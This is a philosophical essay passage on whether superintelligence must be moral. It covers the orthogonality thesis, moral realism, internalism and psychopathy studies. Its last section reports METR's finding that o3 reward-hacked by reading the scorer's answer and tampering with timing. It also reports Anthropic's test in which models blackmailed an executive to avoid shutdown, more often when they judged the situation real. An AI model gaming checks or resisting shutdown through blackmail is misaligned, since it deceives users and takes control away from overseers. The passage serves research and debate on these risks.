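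Some agents may have no fixed final goal. Such an agent might have several conflicting inclinations, with the strongest depending on the situation. It has no single standard that gives it a reason to protect its present goals, so thinking about them could change it a great deal. But the result would depend on the inclinations it started with. An agent that is a little curious, a little kind and very fond of winning might reason its way to any of several settled characters, and it would care about people in only some of these cases.

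Häggström, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, pictures an agent's goals as moving through a space of possible goals until they settle. They can settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if reasoning leads every intelligent agent to the same morality. A third possibility is that they can settle in a moderate number of places, in which case developers would need to start the machine close enough to a good one.

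### If there are moral truths

Moral realism is the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. If realism is true, a superintelligence might discover that paperclips don't matter much. Häggström points out that realism alone wouldn't make the machine safe. It would also have to be true that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truths, and that learning them makes it act on them. He calls the combination a tall order. If each of the three claims had an even chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all three are true would be one in eight.

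The last claim is a strong form of internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements motivate the people who make them. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung reports that in a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% towards its denial, externalism. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so fewer people accept both realism and internalism than these figures might suggest.

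Dung first replies to Müller and Cannon that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world, because writing them is a skill, and still have making paperclips as its only goal. This also partly answers Peter Railton's suggestion that learning about values and learning about the world depend on each other, since a machine could need moral understanding to become intelligent and still not be motivated by it.

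Dung argues that internalists, despite appearances, can accept that a machine might know human values without caring about them. They deny only that someone can sincerely judge an act wrong without feeling any inclination to avoid it. An amoralist might teach moral philosophy superbly and give friends excellent moral advice, yet feel no inclination to follow any of it. Internalists can accept that such people exist and say that when the amoralist calls lying wrong, she isn't sincerely judging it to be wrong. She may only be reporting what others call wrong. Internalists can say the same about a machine that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, but this doesn't make the machine any less dangerous.

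If internalism is true, the professor lacks some moral understanding as well as concern, because she can't make the judgement that an ordinary person makes. But giving her more information wouldn't help, since she can already answer every question correctly. Weaker forms of internalism say only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that they motivate people somewhat. A machine might be neither normal nor rational in the required sense, or its other motives might be stronger.

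The moral truths might also be bad for people. Müller and Cannon admit that ethics could favour human extinction. Häggström mentions a case from Bostrom's 2014 book in which the right thing to do is produce as much pleasure as possible. A perfectly moral machine might then break down human brains to make something that produces more pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested leaving the Milky Way to people and using almost everything else for pleasure, but a machine that cared only about total pleasure would have no reason to do this.

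### People who change their minds

Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Someone who grows up wanting only to be rich may decide at forty that she would rather teach. They argue that if general intelligence allows people to do this, it should allow machines to do it too.

Häggström takes this flexibility as a sign that people are confused about what they want. Bostrom similarly suggests that people let their final goals drift because they often don't know exactly what those goals are. On this view, the woman discovered at forty that she had always wanted respect or a sense of purpose and had been wrong about how to get it. But one can redescribe almost any change of heart by naming a deeper goal that stayed the same, so being able to do so isn't much evidence that people's deepest goals never change.

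Dung also replies that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. That seems too narrow, because people have starved themselves for political causes that, at the least, mattered more to them than food. His better reply is that the final goals of many AI systems may come from a training process that has little to do with their reasoning, and this may not be true of people.

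Many developers train systems by reinforcement learning, in which a formula assigns rewards and the system learns to collect more of them. Dung points out that a system can become very good at collecting rewards of almost any kind. For example, some game-playing programs circle to collect points instead of finishing the game. He leaves open whether this also holds for a system with a wide range of abilities in the real world. If only certain rewards could produce those abilities, a system's intelligence would limit which goals it could have.

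People are good evidence that an intelligent agent can revise its goals, and defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept this. Even a few people who understood morality well but didn't care about it would cast serious doubt on the stronger claim that understanding morality makes an agent care about it.

### Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, a lack of remorse and persistent antisocial behaviour. Dung mentions psychopaths as possible real-life amoralists, while Railton cites their cognitive deficits as a sign that moral learning is connected to other kinds of learning. Three studies tested what psychopathic offenders know.

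In *A cognitive developmental approach to morality* (1995), the psychologist James Blair compared 10 psychopaths with 10 other offenders, using a task that developmental psychologists give to children. Participants hear about moral offences, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. They say whether each act would be all right if the person in charge allowed it. Even young children usually say that hitting would still be wrong, but talking wouldn't.

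The psychopaths didn't make this distinction. They judged that talking, like hitting, would be wrong even with permission, whereas Blair had expected them to treat both as merely against the rules. They were also less likely to mention harm to the victim when explaining their answers. They may not have known what makes an offence moral, or, being detained, they may have condemned everything to look reformed.

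Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl tested the second explanation in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They gave 109 prisoners a similar task but told them how many of the acts belonged to each kind, so condemning everything no longer worked. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they sorted the acts, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did.

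*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared how 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 people from the general population judged moral dilemmas. In some dilemmas, a person could save several others only by physically harming someone, and in others the harm was less direct. All three groups judged direct physical harm less acceptable, and the psychopaths' answers followed much the same pattern as everyone else's.

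These results favour missing concern over missing knowledge, but less strongly than the title of the 2010 paper suggests. A study with only 14 psychopaths can easily miss a moderate difference. The 2012 result is more convincing because the sample is larger and the task is harder to fake, although the link between performance and some components of psychopathy could reflect a partial gap in understanding. All three studies measured answers to questions, and the researchers inferred the lack of concern from the diagnosis and the offenders' records. However, many people who aren't psychopaths also commit crimes that they know to be wrong.

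The tests may also have measured knowledge of what other people call wrong. An internalist would say that the psychopaths have only this knowledge, like the professor who doesn't mean what she teaches. Whichever description is right, we would predict much the same behavior from such a person.

### AI systems that break rules they can state

Researchers can test an AI system's knowledge and conduct on the same task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It gave OpenAI's o3 programming and research tasks that a program scored automatically. In one task, o3 had to write a faster version of some code. It searched the scoring program for the answer that program had already computed and returned it. It also tampered with the timing so that its code would seem fast.

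METR found such cheating in 39 of o3's 128 runs on one set of tasks, about 30%, but in only 8 of 1,087 on another. The model could see how the scoring worked in the first set, which may explain much of the difference. When METR described what o3 had done and asked whether it matched the user's intentions, o3 answered no all ten times. Telling it to solve a task in the intended way made little difference to how often it cheated.

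By the logic of the briefing test, the model wasn't missing knowledge, because it could already say what the user wanted and telling it again hardly helped. The cheating fits Dung's point about reinforcement learning, because a model rewarded for passing automatic checks may learn to pass them by any available means. But METR asked its question separately from the task, and a model might recognise cheating when someone describes it yet fail to think about it while working, as a person can know a rule of grammar and break it in conversation.

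Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several companies in a simulated office where each could read and send emails. In the main scenario, the model learned that an executive was going to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Some models noted in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then attempted it anyway.

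Directly instructing the models not to do such things reduced the blackmail but didn't end it. This suggests that the models gave some weight to the rule, or at least to being told about it, but that something else in the situation often outweighed it. Models, like people, can lack concern to different degrees.

The scenario was highly artificial. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and blackmail is an obvious next event in a story with an affair and a deadline. A model could have been continuing the story instead of pursuing a goal of its own. To investigate this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested.
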